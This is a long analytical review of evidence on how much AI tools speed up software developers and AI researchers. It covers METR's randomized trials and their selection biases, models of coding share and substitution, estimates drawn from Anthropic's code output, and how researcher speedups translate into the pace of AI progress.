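A negative time change means that tasks took less time with AI, so both groups were faster with it. This is easy to misread because METR wrote of "a speedup of -18%", which would literally be a slowdown. Some later summaries said that the slowdown had persisted. Some posts made the opposite mistake, which *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) warns against, and claimed that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. Both intervals include zero, so neither result establishes a speedup.

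Weighting the two estimates by their precision gives a combined time change of about −6%, with an interval of roughly −16% to +5%. This interval includes zero but not a 19% slowdown, which is also outside both groups' individual intervals.

The evidence that AI's effect changed is somewhat stronger than the evidence that AI now saves time. On the log scale, the first trial's estimate is 0.17 and the returning developers' new estimate is −0.20. The difference is 0.37, with a standard error of about 0.16, which puts it a little over two standard errors from zero. The comparison is rough because the first estimate covers all sixteen original developers and the second covers only the ten who returned.

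The new recruits' smaller gain is slightly surprising. If large, mature projects were a major cause of the original slowdown, developers on smaller and newer projects should have gained more. But the gap between the two groups is only about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

### How selection can hide a large speedup

Randomization balances only the tasks that enter an experiment, so it can't correct for which tasks and people stay out. METR had evidence that both kinds of selection were making AI look less useful than it was.

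A growing share of developers said they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, even though METR would pay them to work on tasks of their own choosing. One developer from the first trial reported being "torn" between wanting to help and liking AI. If the developers who refuse to take part are those who gain the most from AI, the experiment misses the largest gains.

Developers who did take part could also hold back individual tasks. In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of developers said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR doesn't report what share of tasks was held back. One developer said they avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

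An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has eight ordinary tasks that each take 100 minutes without AI and 95 with it, and two tasks well suited to AI that each take 600 minutes without it and 120 with it. In total, the tasks take 2,000 minutes without AI and 1,000 with it, so AI doubles the developer's speed. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the remaining eight take 800 minutes without AI and 760 with it, and even a perfectly run experiment would measure a time change of −5%. Adding thousands more developers who behave the same way would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the error.

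In general, the true ratio of time with AI to time without it is

$$R = (1 - h)\,R_s + h\,R_w$$

where $R_s$ is the ratio on submitted tasks, $R_w$ is the ratio on withheld tasks, and *h* is the share of working time, measured without AI, that the withheld tasks would take. In the example, that is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.5.

METR argues that selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. That is some reassurance, but the formula depends on hours, and developers have most reason to withhold long tasks. In the example, two tasks out of ten account for 60% of the hours. If the second experiment's −6% is right for the submitted tasks, the speed factor on all tasks would be:

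| Share of hours withheld | If AI halves the time on withheld tasks | If AI cuts it by 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.12 | 1.15 |
| 30% | 1.24 | 1.39 |
| 60% | 1.48 | 2.0 |

Nobody knows which row is closest. The table also leaves out the developers who refused to take part at all.

The pay cut probably increased the selection. A developer who had to do a 20-hour task without AI would have earned $3,000 in the first trial but only $1,000 in the second. METR thinks that higher expectations of AI were the main cause of the extra selection and that lower pay contributed. Because both changed between the trials, the rise in refusals doesn't measure how much the tools improved.

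Selection continued after developers submitted their tasks. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. In the first trial, developers had left almost equal numbers of tasks unfinished with and without AI. The imbalance in the repeat would make AI look slower if the tasks developers abandoned when they couldn't use AI were the hard ones.

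### Biases that could go either way

Agents also made working time harder to define. Suppose a fix takes 45 minutes by hand. With an agent, the developer writes instructions for 10 minutes, does something unrelated for 40 minutes while the agent works, and then reviews the result for 10 minutes. Counting only the time the developer spends on the fix gives 20 minutes, a time change of −56%. Counting from start to finish gives 60 minutes, a time change of +33%. Developers told METR that it was hard to report their time when working this way, and METR considers its time measurements unreliable for those who ran several agents at once.

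Running several agents at once may produce some of the largest gains. In METR's analysis of Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff, the person with the highest estimated time savings averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR suggests that trials in which developers complete one issue at a time may therefore understate what AI can do. The pattern is weak, since one unusual person accounts for much of it, and the extra tasks that people run in parallel may be less valuable.

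Some developers said the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they could use AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. METR doesn't say which condition produced better work, so the direction of this bias is unknown.

Others said that agents had changed which tasks they attempted. Even if nobody avoided the experiment, researchers would therefore still have to decide which tasks to time. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents, which take one hour each, and half writing pull requests, which take five hours each. AI cuts the time for a pull request to one hour but doesn't change the time for a document.

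Before AI, the engineer wrote four documents and 0.8 of a pull request in an eight-hour day. That work takes 4.8 hours with AI, so the speed factor on the old tasks is 8/4.8, or 1.67. With AI, the engineer writes four documents and four pull requests a day. That work would take 24 hours without AI, so the speed factor on the new tasks is 24/8, or 3. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, AI raises it by a factor of 2.24.

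All three figures describe the same tool and the same engineer. METR thinks the tasks in its two trials were probably between the old kind and the new kind. The trials' results could therefore be above or below the gain in value, even if nobody had withheld anything.

### What an outside reanalysis adds

METR published the data, and *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used them to look for differences between tasks and between developers. It estimated that AI cut task times by 6% across the whole sample, which matches the combined figure above.

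TFD found that AI cut completion time by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast it would save at least 60 minutes, and by 5% on other tasks. This is weak evidence that developers could tell which tasks suited AI. TFD gave no confidence intervals, and the 60-minute cut-off was chosen partly because it produced a larger difference. The difference is about 0.08 on the log scale, and its standard error must be around 0.12 or more, given the precision of the overall estimate. The split also confounds suitability with task size, because AI can't save an hour on a task that takes 40 minutes by hand.

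TFD also fitted a model that lets AI's effect vary by developer. The largest estimated effect for any developer was a 25% cut. The model pulls individual estimates towards the average, which reduces but doesn't eliminate the role of luck in the highest one.

TFD then roughly estimated the effect of selection. It assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing, that the missing tasks had a 7-point advantage (the gap between 5% and 12%), and that the missing developers were like the one who gained most. Averaging 6% with 13% gives about 10% for ordinary developers, and averaging 25% with 32% gives about 29% for the missing ones. These average to 19%, close to the 20% that TFD reports.

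TFD deliberately aimed for a high estimate, and says that the calculation can't correct for selection and isn't a best guess. The estimate could still be too low, because it bases its figure for a large gain on tasks that developers were willing to do by hand. The developer who avoided 20-hour tasks described a saving of 90%, though such descriptions may not be reliable.

### Could the refusals be another misjudgement?

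In the first trial, AI slowed developers down, but they believed it was saving them 20% of their time. A sceptic could say that developers who refuse to work without AI are making the same mistake, so their refusal is no evidence of a hidden speedup. METR partly concedes this in its note on task substitution, saying that people divide their time according to how much they think AI helps, which may differ from how much it does.

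For withheld tasks, I think the sceptic's reply is only partly right, because it confuses two kinds of judgement.

Developers can be wrong about how much time AI saves on average and still be right about which tasks it helps with most. The bias from withholding tasks depends only on the second judgement. A developer who expects AI to cut a task from 20 hours to two may be wrong about the size of the saving, but if that task still benefits more than the average one, leaving it out lowers the estimated time saving.

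The first trial gives some evidence that developers have this ability, since AI caused no slowdown on the tasks where they expected it to help most. TFD's 12% and 5% also suggest this, though the difference between them could be noise.

Refusing to take part is weaker evidence. It depends partly on how much a person thinks AI helps overall, which the developers in the first trial misjudged. It also depends on how unpleasant the person finds the work without AI. One new recruit compared working the old way to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, but people take Ubers when they are tired as well as to save time. Some developers may also have lost practice at working without AI.

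If the sceptic were entirely right, and the withheld tasks and missing developers were no different from the rest, they would not be a reason to adjust the experiment's −6% towards a larger speedup. The best estimate would then be −6%, and the sceptic's argument would not justify returning to +19%.

METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. It bases its view that AI helped more on conversations with participants, which are open to the same doubts as other self-reports. The change among the returning developers also supports that view. The third premise is therefore probably false if it means that a slowdown of about 19% continued with later tools. A sceptic could still claim only that late-2025 tools made no difference to speed, citing intervals that include zero, but the likely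 direction of the selection effects counts against this.

### What other designs gain and lose

METR listed six other ways to measure the effect of AI on productivity. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews, held in July and August 2025, with 16 people with experience running experiments on how AI affects human performance. The interviews covered fields from biosecurity to software. The sample is small, and only one interviewee worked at an AI company, but the problems they described are much like the ones METR ran into. A recurring one is the trade-off between keeping the work realistic and controlling who uses AI.

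The smallest change would be to keep METR's design but run shorter experiments and pay participants more. People who won't give up AI for months might do so for a week if paid enough. Short studies also leave less time for participants to break the rules or for the tools to change. But they miss long projects and any benefit that takes time to appear. The cost is also likely to rise, because METR expects work without AI to take more and more extra effort as the tools improve.

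Researchers could instead give everyone the same task. Developers then can't withhold the tasks that suit AI, and other teams can repeat the experiment. But the result depends heavily on the task, as the 56% time saving on a toy web server showed. A fixed task also takes developers away from code they know well, where AI may help least. Researchers can avoid asking anyone to work without AI by comparing two models, as in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), but this measures the gain from a better model rather than from AI as a whole.

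Another option is to randomize people, so that each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then no longer choose tasks knowing that each one might be randomly assigned to be done without AI, and those with AI could work as they normally do, including with several agents. But METR expects even more developers to refuse, since they might have to do the whole study without AI. The estimate would also be less precise, because differences between people would no longer cancel out. If developers' speeds vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 on the log scale, comparing 28 people with 29 others gives a standard error of at least 0.11, compared with about 0.06 for the second experiment's combined estimate.

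Researchers can avoid asking anyone to give up AI by studying a rollout that is happening anyway. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that companies often introduce tools in phases, which creates a comparison at little extra cost. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used differences in when 718 firms adopted AI coding tools to estimate the tools' effects. After firms adopted agents, pull requests rose by 23%, but completed work items rose by a small, statistically insignificant amount, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

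This design captures effects on colleagues that METR's trials would miss, such as the longer code reviews that Chen and Stratton found. It assumes that firms that adopted early would otherwise have developed like those that adopted late or never. Chen and Stratton argue that the time needed for security checks and legal approval often determines when a firm adopts. This is plausible, but a firm may also buy AI tools as part of a larger reorganization. Their figures also average over everyone at a firm, including people who never used the tools, so they are weak evidence about the most active users.

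Records of how people use AI are even easier to collect, and they cover the heavy users who avoid trials. But they don't show how long the same work would have taken without AI. For its transcript analysis, METR had a language model estimate that time, but could check the model against only 34 human estimates. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones. In eight of the pull requests used for this check, all by one person, about 47% of the estimated time was for work that person wouldn't have done without AI.

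Questionnaires have the same weakness, but they are easy to run inside AI companies, where access for a trial may be hard to get. METR recommends surveying managers or productivity researchers in preference to the people doing the work. It also suggests asking developers how much they would need to be paid to give up AI for a month, then taking it away from some of them. The payment they asked for would measure the reluctance to work without AI that spoiled the second experiment. It would also reflect how much developers believe AI helps and how much they enjoy using it, so it couldn't replace a measurement of speed.

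METR's remaining option is to test agents working alone on tasks. These tests don't need volunteers willing to work without AI, and researchers can repeat them for every new model. But a developer's gain from using an agent also depends on how the developer chooses tasks, writes instructions and checks the results, which these tests don't measure.

Some problems affect every design that compares people with and without AI. Participants always know whether they have it, so those without it may work more slowly because they are annoyed or expect to do badly, which would exaggerate AI's benefit. The tools can also change during a study. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed that a model had started refusing more requests, though its name stayed the same. Researchers can ask a model's developer for a fixed version, but few people may still be using that version by the time the results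 are published.

Paskov and colleagues recommend basing policy on several studies with different designs. This works best when the studies' likely biases run in opposite directions. METR's second experiment probably understates the gain from AI, while its transcript analysis probably overstates it. The two don't yet give a reliable range, because the experiment covers open-source developers and the transcript analysis covers seven of METR's own staff. METR has proposed testing the transcript method against a randomized trial, which would compare both estimates for the same people.

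## From coding speed to research output

The fourth premise of the argument is that AI research is similar enough to the work in METR's 2025 trial for the slowdown to apply to it too. AI may affect coding differently in a research team than in an open-source project. Coding is also only part of a researcher's job, so how much a change in coding speed affects research output depends on the rest of the job.

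### How AI research differs from maintaining old software

The trial included some AI work, since developer Quentin Anthony worked on GPT-NeoX, a library for training language models. Other developers maintained projects such as jsdom and stdlib, where each change has to fit with code that many people already rely on.

Some code at AI companies is like that. Many teams share the systems that run large training jobs, and a mistake there can be expensive. But researchers also write scripts for a single experiment, which may be only a few hundred lines long and aren't needed afterward. These scripts often involve a method or library that is new to the researcher. In the trial, the slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew well, so AI should help more with these scripts than it did there.

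The code at AI companies is also younger. The projects in the trial averaged about ten years old, while Anthropic was founded in 2021. Younger code probably contains fewer odd-looking lines that have to stay because older data depends on them. If AI companies' codebases are also smaller, they may not stay that way. Anthropic reports that each of its staff merges eight times as much code as before, and at that rate one year would add as much code as eight years used to.

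Code for experiments can meet lower quality standards, which also favours AI. According to METR's note *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' test-passing fixes. Some of the rejected fixes would be good enough for an experiment that one person runs once, because missing documentation or the wrong style doesn't change the result, but a subtly wrong fix would be no better in research than elsewhere.

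AI's effect on productivity might be worse in research than in ordinary software development, because research results can be hard to check. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to implement a new training method, and the resulting model performs slightly worse than the old one. The idea may be bad, or the agent may have introduced a bug that harms training without stopping it. The maintainer of jsdom can compare the code's behaviour with a web specification, but there is no specification for how well an untested training method should perform. The researcher has to read the code closely or run more experiments, so AI could help produce a result sooner but increase the time needed to check it.

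Other research tasks are unusually easy to check. For example, an agent trying to make a training script run faster without making the model worse can measure speed and model quality after every change and keep the changes that help. Some AI research work therefore suits agents better than maintenance does, and some suits them worse.

Unwritten knowledge probably doesn't favour AI in either setting. A researcher may know that nobody trusts a certain old result, or that a colleague tried the same idea last year and gave up. Models could at least learn from an open-source project's public code and discussions during training, whereas an AI company keeps most of its code and failed experiments secret. The company can give its own models access to those records, but they contain only what its researchers wrote down.

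Experiments also make errors more harmful. Suppose AI saves two hours of coding but adds 5 percentage points to the chance that a bug ruins a 40-hour run. The expected loss is also two hours of run time, and the computing power costs money. But long runs make an agent's delays less important, since a researcher who already waits for experiments is probably used to switching between tasks. An agent can also watch a run overnight and restart it after a crash, which saves time even if coding is no faster.

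These differences make it hard to justify applying the 19% figure to AI research as a whole. It is most likely to hold for experts working on shared training systems and least likely to hold for short experimental scripts. That is a reason to expect AI to have done better on those scripts, but it doesn't establish how much better.

### The share of time spent coding

The effect on total working time depends on how much of the job is coding. Let *f* be the share of a researcher's working time that goes into coding without AI, and *s* the speed factor for coding. If the other work takes as long as before, and the old total counts as 1, then

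$$\text{new time} = (1-f) + \frac{f}{s}$$

By Amdahl's law, a change in coding speed affects only the share of the job spent coding. If that share is half and METR's speed factor of 0.84 applies, the same work takes 0.5 + 0.5/0.84, or about 1.095, times as long, an increase of about 9.5%. METR's confidence interval for the time change, +2% to +39%, becomes +1% to about +20% for the whole job.

If AI instead makes coding eight times as fast, the new time is 0.5 + 0.5/8, or 0.5625, so the total speed factor is about 1.8. Here are the total speed factors for other combinations:

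| Coding speed factor | 30% coding | 50% coding | 70% coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.33 | 1.54 |
| 8 | 1.36 | 1.78 | 2.58 |
| Unlimited | 1.43 | 2.00 | 3.33 |

The bottom row shows how much the rest of the job limits the gains from faster coding. A researcher who spends half the week coding can at most double their output through faster coding alone, even if coding takes no time. A forecast of tenfold faster research therefore depends on AI also speeding up other work or changing what researchers do.

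The formula counts working time, as METR did in its trials, so it leaves out the days that pass while an experiment runs. Suppose a project takes 20 days: five of coding, five of other work and ten of waiting for training runs. If coding becomes eight times as fast, the working time falls from ten days to 5.6, a speed factor of 1.8, but the project still takes 15.6 days, a factor of only 1.3. The researcher can use the time saved for a second project if the company has enough computing power for its experiments.

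### When researchers can change what they do

The formula also assumes that a researcher keeps doing the same mix of work. For example, a researcher who spends two hours designing each experiment and two hours coding it completes ten experiments in a 40-hour week. If AI cuts the coding to 15 minutes, each experiment takes 2.25 hours and the researcher can complete almost 18 a week.

But the researcher could also keep to ten ideas a week and code eight versions of each. That would still take 20 hours of design and 20 hours of coding, but produce eight times as much code. This is better than testing 18 separate ideas only if the researcher learns enough from the extra versions. Running eight versions could replace a lot of careful thought when the right settings are hard to guess, but if the idea itself is bad, all eight will fail.

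Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which here measures how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other work. With a standard production function and researchers who divide their time as well as possible, the total gain is

$$U = \left[f s^{\sigma-1} + (1-f)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

At *σ* = 0, extra code is useless without a matching amount of other work, and this reduces to the earlier formula. At *σ* = 1 the expression above is undefined, but the gain approaches $s^f$. For a researcher who spends half the time coding, the results are:

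| Elasticity *σ* | Total if coding speed is 0.84 | Total if coding speed is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 4.50 |

Changing the mix of work barely changes how a 19% coding slowdown affects research output, but it greatly changes the effect of an eightfold speedup. *σ* therefore matters little for working out what the 2025 result would mean for research. It matters much more for forecasting the effect of much better tools, and it is much harder to measure than coding speed.

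### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this figure in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* to estimate the labour acceleration, the multiple by which AI speeds up researchers' own work before limits such as computing power apply. The note reflects Kwa's own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second human did.

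People may have changed how many hours they spend coding, so eight times as much code doesn't mean that coding is eight times as fast. If researchers had started out spending half their time on coding and kept the same mix of work, their code output could at most have doubled, however fast coding became. An eightfold rise requires more code for each hour of other work, so if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, Anthropic's figure is evidence that the mix has changed.

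Kwa assumes that each line is indeed as good and as concise as before 2025, that coding took half of researchers' time before AI, and that AI doesn't speed up anything except coding. In the simplest model, which corresponds to *σ* = 1, researchers still spend half their time coding. If *M* is the rise in code output, the gain in research output is

$$U = M^f = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

For other values of *σ*, Kwa works backwards from the eightfold rise to the coding speed that would produce it:

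| Elasticity *σ* | Coding speed needed | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The last column changes surprisingly little. If code can't easily replace other work, researchers spend less time on it, so coding must have become extremely fast to produce eight times as much code, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code can easily replace other work, researchers spend nearly all their time on it, and a much smaller speedup explains the output. Kwa thinks the coding speedup is below 23 and Anthropic's contributors still spend more than 17% of their time coding, which would put *σ* at 0.5 or higher.

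The title of Kwa's note comes from an approximation for values of *σ* near 1:

$$\Delta \ln U \approx f(1-f)\left[-\ln M + \frac{(\ln M)^2}{2}\right](\sigma-1)$$

The bracket is zero when $\ln M = 2$, or $M = e^2 \approx 7.4$. Anthropic's figure of eight happens to be close to that, so *σ* has almost no effect on the answer.

The coincidence matters less than it seems to, because if the true rise in code were fourfold, changing *σ* from 0.5 to 2 would only move the estimate from about 2.1 to 1.9. The share of time spent coding matters much more. The simplest model gives 1.9 if that share is 30%, 2.8 if it is 50%, and 4.3 if it is 70%. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people said was reasonable, and admits substantial uncertainty about it. A record of how Anthropic's researchers spent their time before AI would improve this estimate more than any further work on *σ*.

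Kwa also models the case where AI speeds up low-stakes coding more than high-stakes coding. The speedup on high-stakes coding is assumed to be the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes coding, so a 27-fold speedup on low-stakes coding implies a threefold speedup on high-stakes coding. If between 30% and 90% of coding time went to low-stakes code before AI, research output increases by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7. Kwa's overall estimate is a factor of about 2.5.

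### Longer code and wasted work

All these figures are based on lines of code, and AI may use more lines to do the same job. Kwa looked for evidence of this in METR's 2025 trial. Among the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI allowed, completed pull requests added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when it was allowed. Kwa takes 1.83 as a central estimate but calls it "sketchy". Becker and colleagues compared lines per hour of forecast work and found a smaller difference that could be due to chance. Agents have also changed a lot since the trial.

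Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise in code. The model with low- and high-stakes code then gives a gain in research output between 1.84 and 2.08, so this correction alone could reduce the estimated gain to about 2.

Kwa doubts that the correction should be much larger than that. Code per contributor was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code by the end of 2025, so a switch from concise humans to wordy models can't explain most of the later increase. This argument is reasonable, though Kwa grants that code could get more bloated as researchers produce more than they have time to read.

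Some of the extra code may also do new things that barely matter. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for following long agent runs, a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other, and a complete repeat of a project's statistics for one sanity check. People rarely did such things by hand. Kwa suggests a minimum value for this work. If AI makes a job 25 times faster and someone thinks it's worth spending an hour on, that hour should be worth at least as much as an hour of ordinary coding. The job would have taken 25 hours by hand, so each of those hours is worth at least a twenty-fifth of an ordinary one.

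That reasoning, like Kwa's whole calculation, depends on researchers using their time well. Kwa infers how valuable code is from how much of it people choose to produce. If they write code because agents are fun to use, or because managers can easily count it, the eightfold rise would partly reflect badly spent time. In 2025, METR's developers kept using AI tools that slowed them down. Kwa attributes part of their misjudgement to inexperience with AI, which wouldn't apply to Anthropic's staff, but METR had found no clear sign that experience reduced the slowdown.

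Nate Rush, who worked on the 2025 trial, agrees that a doubling is plausible but thinks that Kwa infers too much from a single metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, Rush argues, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. In the simplest model, that gives a gain of only 1.6. The estimate depends on both the real increase and the coding share:

| Real rise in useful code | 30% coding | 50% coding | 70% coding |
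|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 4.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

Kwa's conclusion that the gain is probably above 2 holds in the middle of this table but not in much of the rest. Rush proposes two moderate corrections, which together are enough to bring the estimate well below 2.

Rush also questions whom the figure describes. Anthropic reports the average for everyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months, so the eightfold rise need not apply to a typical contributor. If nine of ten equally productive people doubled their output and the tenth produced 62 times as much as before, the average would still rise eightfold. But applying Kwa's simplest model to each person separately would give an average gain of about 2.1 times, rather than the 2.8 times it gives for a uniform eightfold rise, because in that model each further increase in code adds less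 value. Some contributors also work on products rather than research, and Kwa accepts that Anthropic's research would be speeding up less if the gains were concentrated in product work.

The assumption that AI helps only with coding, by contrast, lowers the estimate. If AI also made the other half of the job 1.3 times as fast, the simplest model would give 3.2 instead of 2.8. Kwa's note is fairly good evidence that AI was making Anthropic's researchers faster by mid-2026, because only very large corrections would eliminate the gain. It is weaker evidence that the gain was more than twofold.

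AI progress depends on computing power as well as labour, so a labour acceleration of 2.8 would make it less than 2.8 times as fast. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that the pace of research is proportional to labour acceleration to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. With computing power unchanged, 2.8 times the labour gives about 1.8 times the pace, and doubling the pace takes a labour acceleration of 3.5. Kwa's estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had not come close to doubling its overall pace of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) later estimated that pace directly.

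Kwa doesn't find the smaller figure reassuring. By the same rule, tripling computing power each year would by itself raise research input about 1.6-fold a year. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while labour acceleration reached 3.5, research would proceed about five times as fast, but AI's help would account for only a doubling.

### A trial on a fixed research task

Kwa had to infer the gain from output that people chose to produce. In November 2026, METR published a pilot of a more direct method, in which everyone works on the same research task with a randomly assigned AI model. Participants used either Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, or the newer Claude Fable 5. They had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. Researchers do it often, so a faster script lets them run more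 experiments on the same hardware.

METR couldn't time how long people took to finish the task because it has no natural end: there might always be another way to save a few seconds. Instead, it measured how long participants with Fable 5 took to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 had reached after eight hours. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours, so the speed factor is 8/4.4, or about 1.8.

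This design avoids the selection problems of METR's second experiment, but it compares two AI models and doesn't measure how fast people work without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast at this task as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them about 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them down as much as the tools of early 2025 slowed METR's developers, Fable 5 would make them only 1.5 times as fast. The ratio between the two models is 1.8 in both cases, so it isn't comparable to the 0.84 from 2025, which compares working with AI to working without it.

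The speed factor also depends on how quickly progress on the task slows down. If progress slows sharply, the factor can be large even when the difference in results is small. Suppose participants with the older model cut a script's running time from 60 minutes to 31 in the first 4.4 hours, and to 30 after 8 hours. If participants with the newer model reached 30 minutes after 4.4 hours, they would count as 1.8 times as fast, although their scripts would be only one minute faster at that point. Saving 3.6 hours of work is still useful if that last minute matters.

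This task also suits AI better than most research tasks do, because a computer can measure a script's running time after each change and the participants didn't have to decide whether a faster script was worth having. METR published the result as a research note, a format for unpolished work that gets less review than its research posts. The result is best treated as a sign that the method works and that the newer model helped noticeably more on one piece of research engineering.

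Switching models barely changed how quickly developers merged code in an analysis by Yining Hua of Harvard, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article. Hua treated a US export-control order as an accidental experiment. The order cut off access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 for about two and a half weeks, and developers who had been using it mostly went back to Claude Opus 4.8. Five model upgrades in 2026 also brought no reliable increase in merged work, while starting to use a coding agent had a much larger effect.

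Both results can be right. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, so the developers may have lost less from the switch than METR's participants gained. Merging also depends on reviewers, who don't get faster when a colleague has a better model, and work begun before the cut-off may have kept the number of merges up for part of that short period. Still, the contrast is a useful warning that a model can make people much faster at a well-specified task without visibly changing the amount of finished work.

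### Checkable work and research judgement

Running a trial for every new model would be slow, so METR also tests what models can do on research tasks by themselves. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's results for public models up to November. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and a model's "time horizon" is the length of task it can usually complete. For this update, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones.

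Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker on tasks that need judgement than on coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. In one open-ended task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The test-design task is especially relevant because designing evaluations is a normal part of AI research. It is also METR's speciality, so its staff should be good judges.

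The gap probably comes from how companies train these models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, which is easy when a computer can check the answer and hard when nobody will know for months whether a research direction was a good choice. Epoch AI, a research institute, found a similar pattern when it examined whether AI capabilities had accelerated. The three measures that showed acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to check.

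METR's evaluations of unreleased or restricted models also separate these kinds of work. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used an open-ended research task that ends in a written report, a test of conceptual reasoning, and a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The speedrun has a clear score, but the quality of a research report is a matter of judgment. METR (2026) considered the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, a substantial step above the publicly available Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, and based this mainly on the speedrun result and information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. It made these observations in September, before finalising its longer study of Anthropic, and Anthropic could review and edit the text.

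Tests on ordinary work support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The two models in the title had the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities. Epoch AI analyses AI trends rather than training models, but both kinds of work need people who can tell whether an analysis makes sense.

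A related dispute is about how far time horizons apply outside METR's tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measure with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report from their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may arise because the extrapolations use models' general benchmark scores instead of METR's measurements. But one would also expect a gap in this direction if real research has more unclear goals and hard-to-check results than METR's tasks do.

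These results don't rule out that AI helps with judgement, because a model that fails at a task by itself can still save a researcher time on it, for instance by producing ten poor test designs, one of which suggests something better. But they suggest that the non-coding part of research is speeding up less than coding, which would limit the overall speedup. Under the coding-share formula, a researcher who used to spend half the time coding and now codes eight times as fast spends almost 90% of the remaining time on non-coding work. Doubling coding speed again, to sixteen times the original, would raise the total speed factor only from 1.78 to 1.88. Keeping coding at eight times its original speed and making the other work 1.3 times as fast would raise it to 2.24.

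## What has been measured inside an AI company

The fifth premise of the argument is that AI progress won't accelerate soon unless AI makes researchers faster. Kwa estimated that AI had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers by mid-2026, but that doesn't necessarily double how fast the company's models improve. During that summer and autumn, METR used Anthropic's internal data to examine the pace of improvement. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

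### From faster researchers to faster progress

A company can improve its models by training them with more computing power, or by finding algorithms and training methods that use it more efficiently. Faster researchers mainly help with the second. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs. If researchers found algorithmic improvements twice as fast while training runs kept growing at their old rate, overall progress would be 2/3 × 2 + 1/3, or about 1.67 times as fast.

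Researchers who work twice as fast won't find improvements twice as fast, because they need chips to test their ideas. Suppose a team thinks of ten good ideas a week and has enough chips to test ten. If AI doubles the team's speed, the team has twenty ideas a week but can still test only ten. The extra speed helps, since the team can pick the best ten or design each test more carefully, but the team learns less than it would from twenty experiments.

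Greenblatt's rule of thumb for this step, which Kwa also used, covers only the pace of research. Adding the share of progress that comes from larger training runs gives the full conversion:

$$P = \tfrac{2}{3}\,L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45} + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

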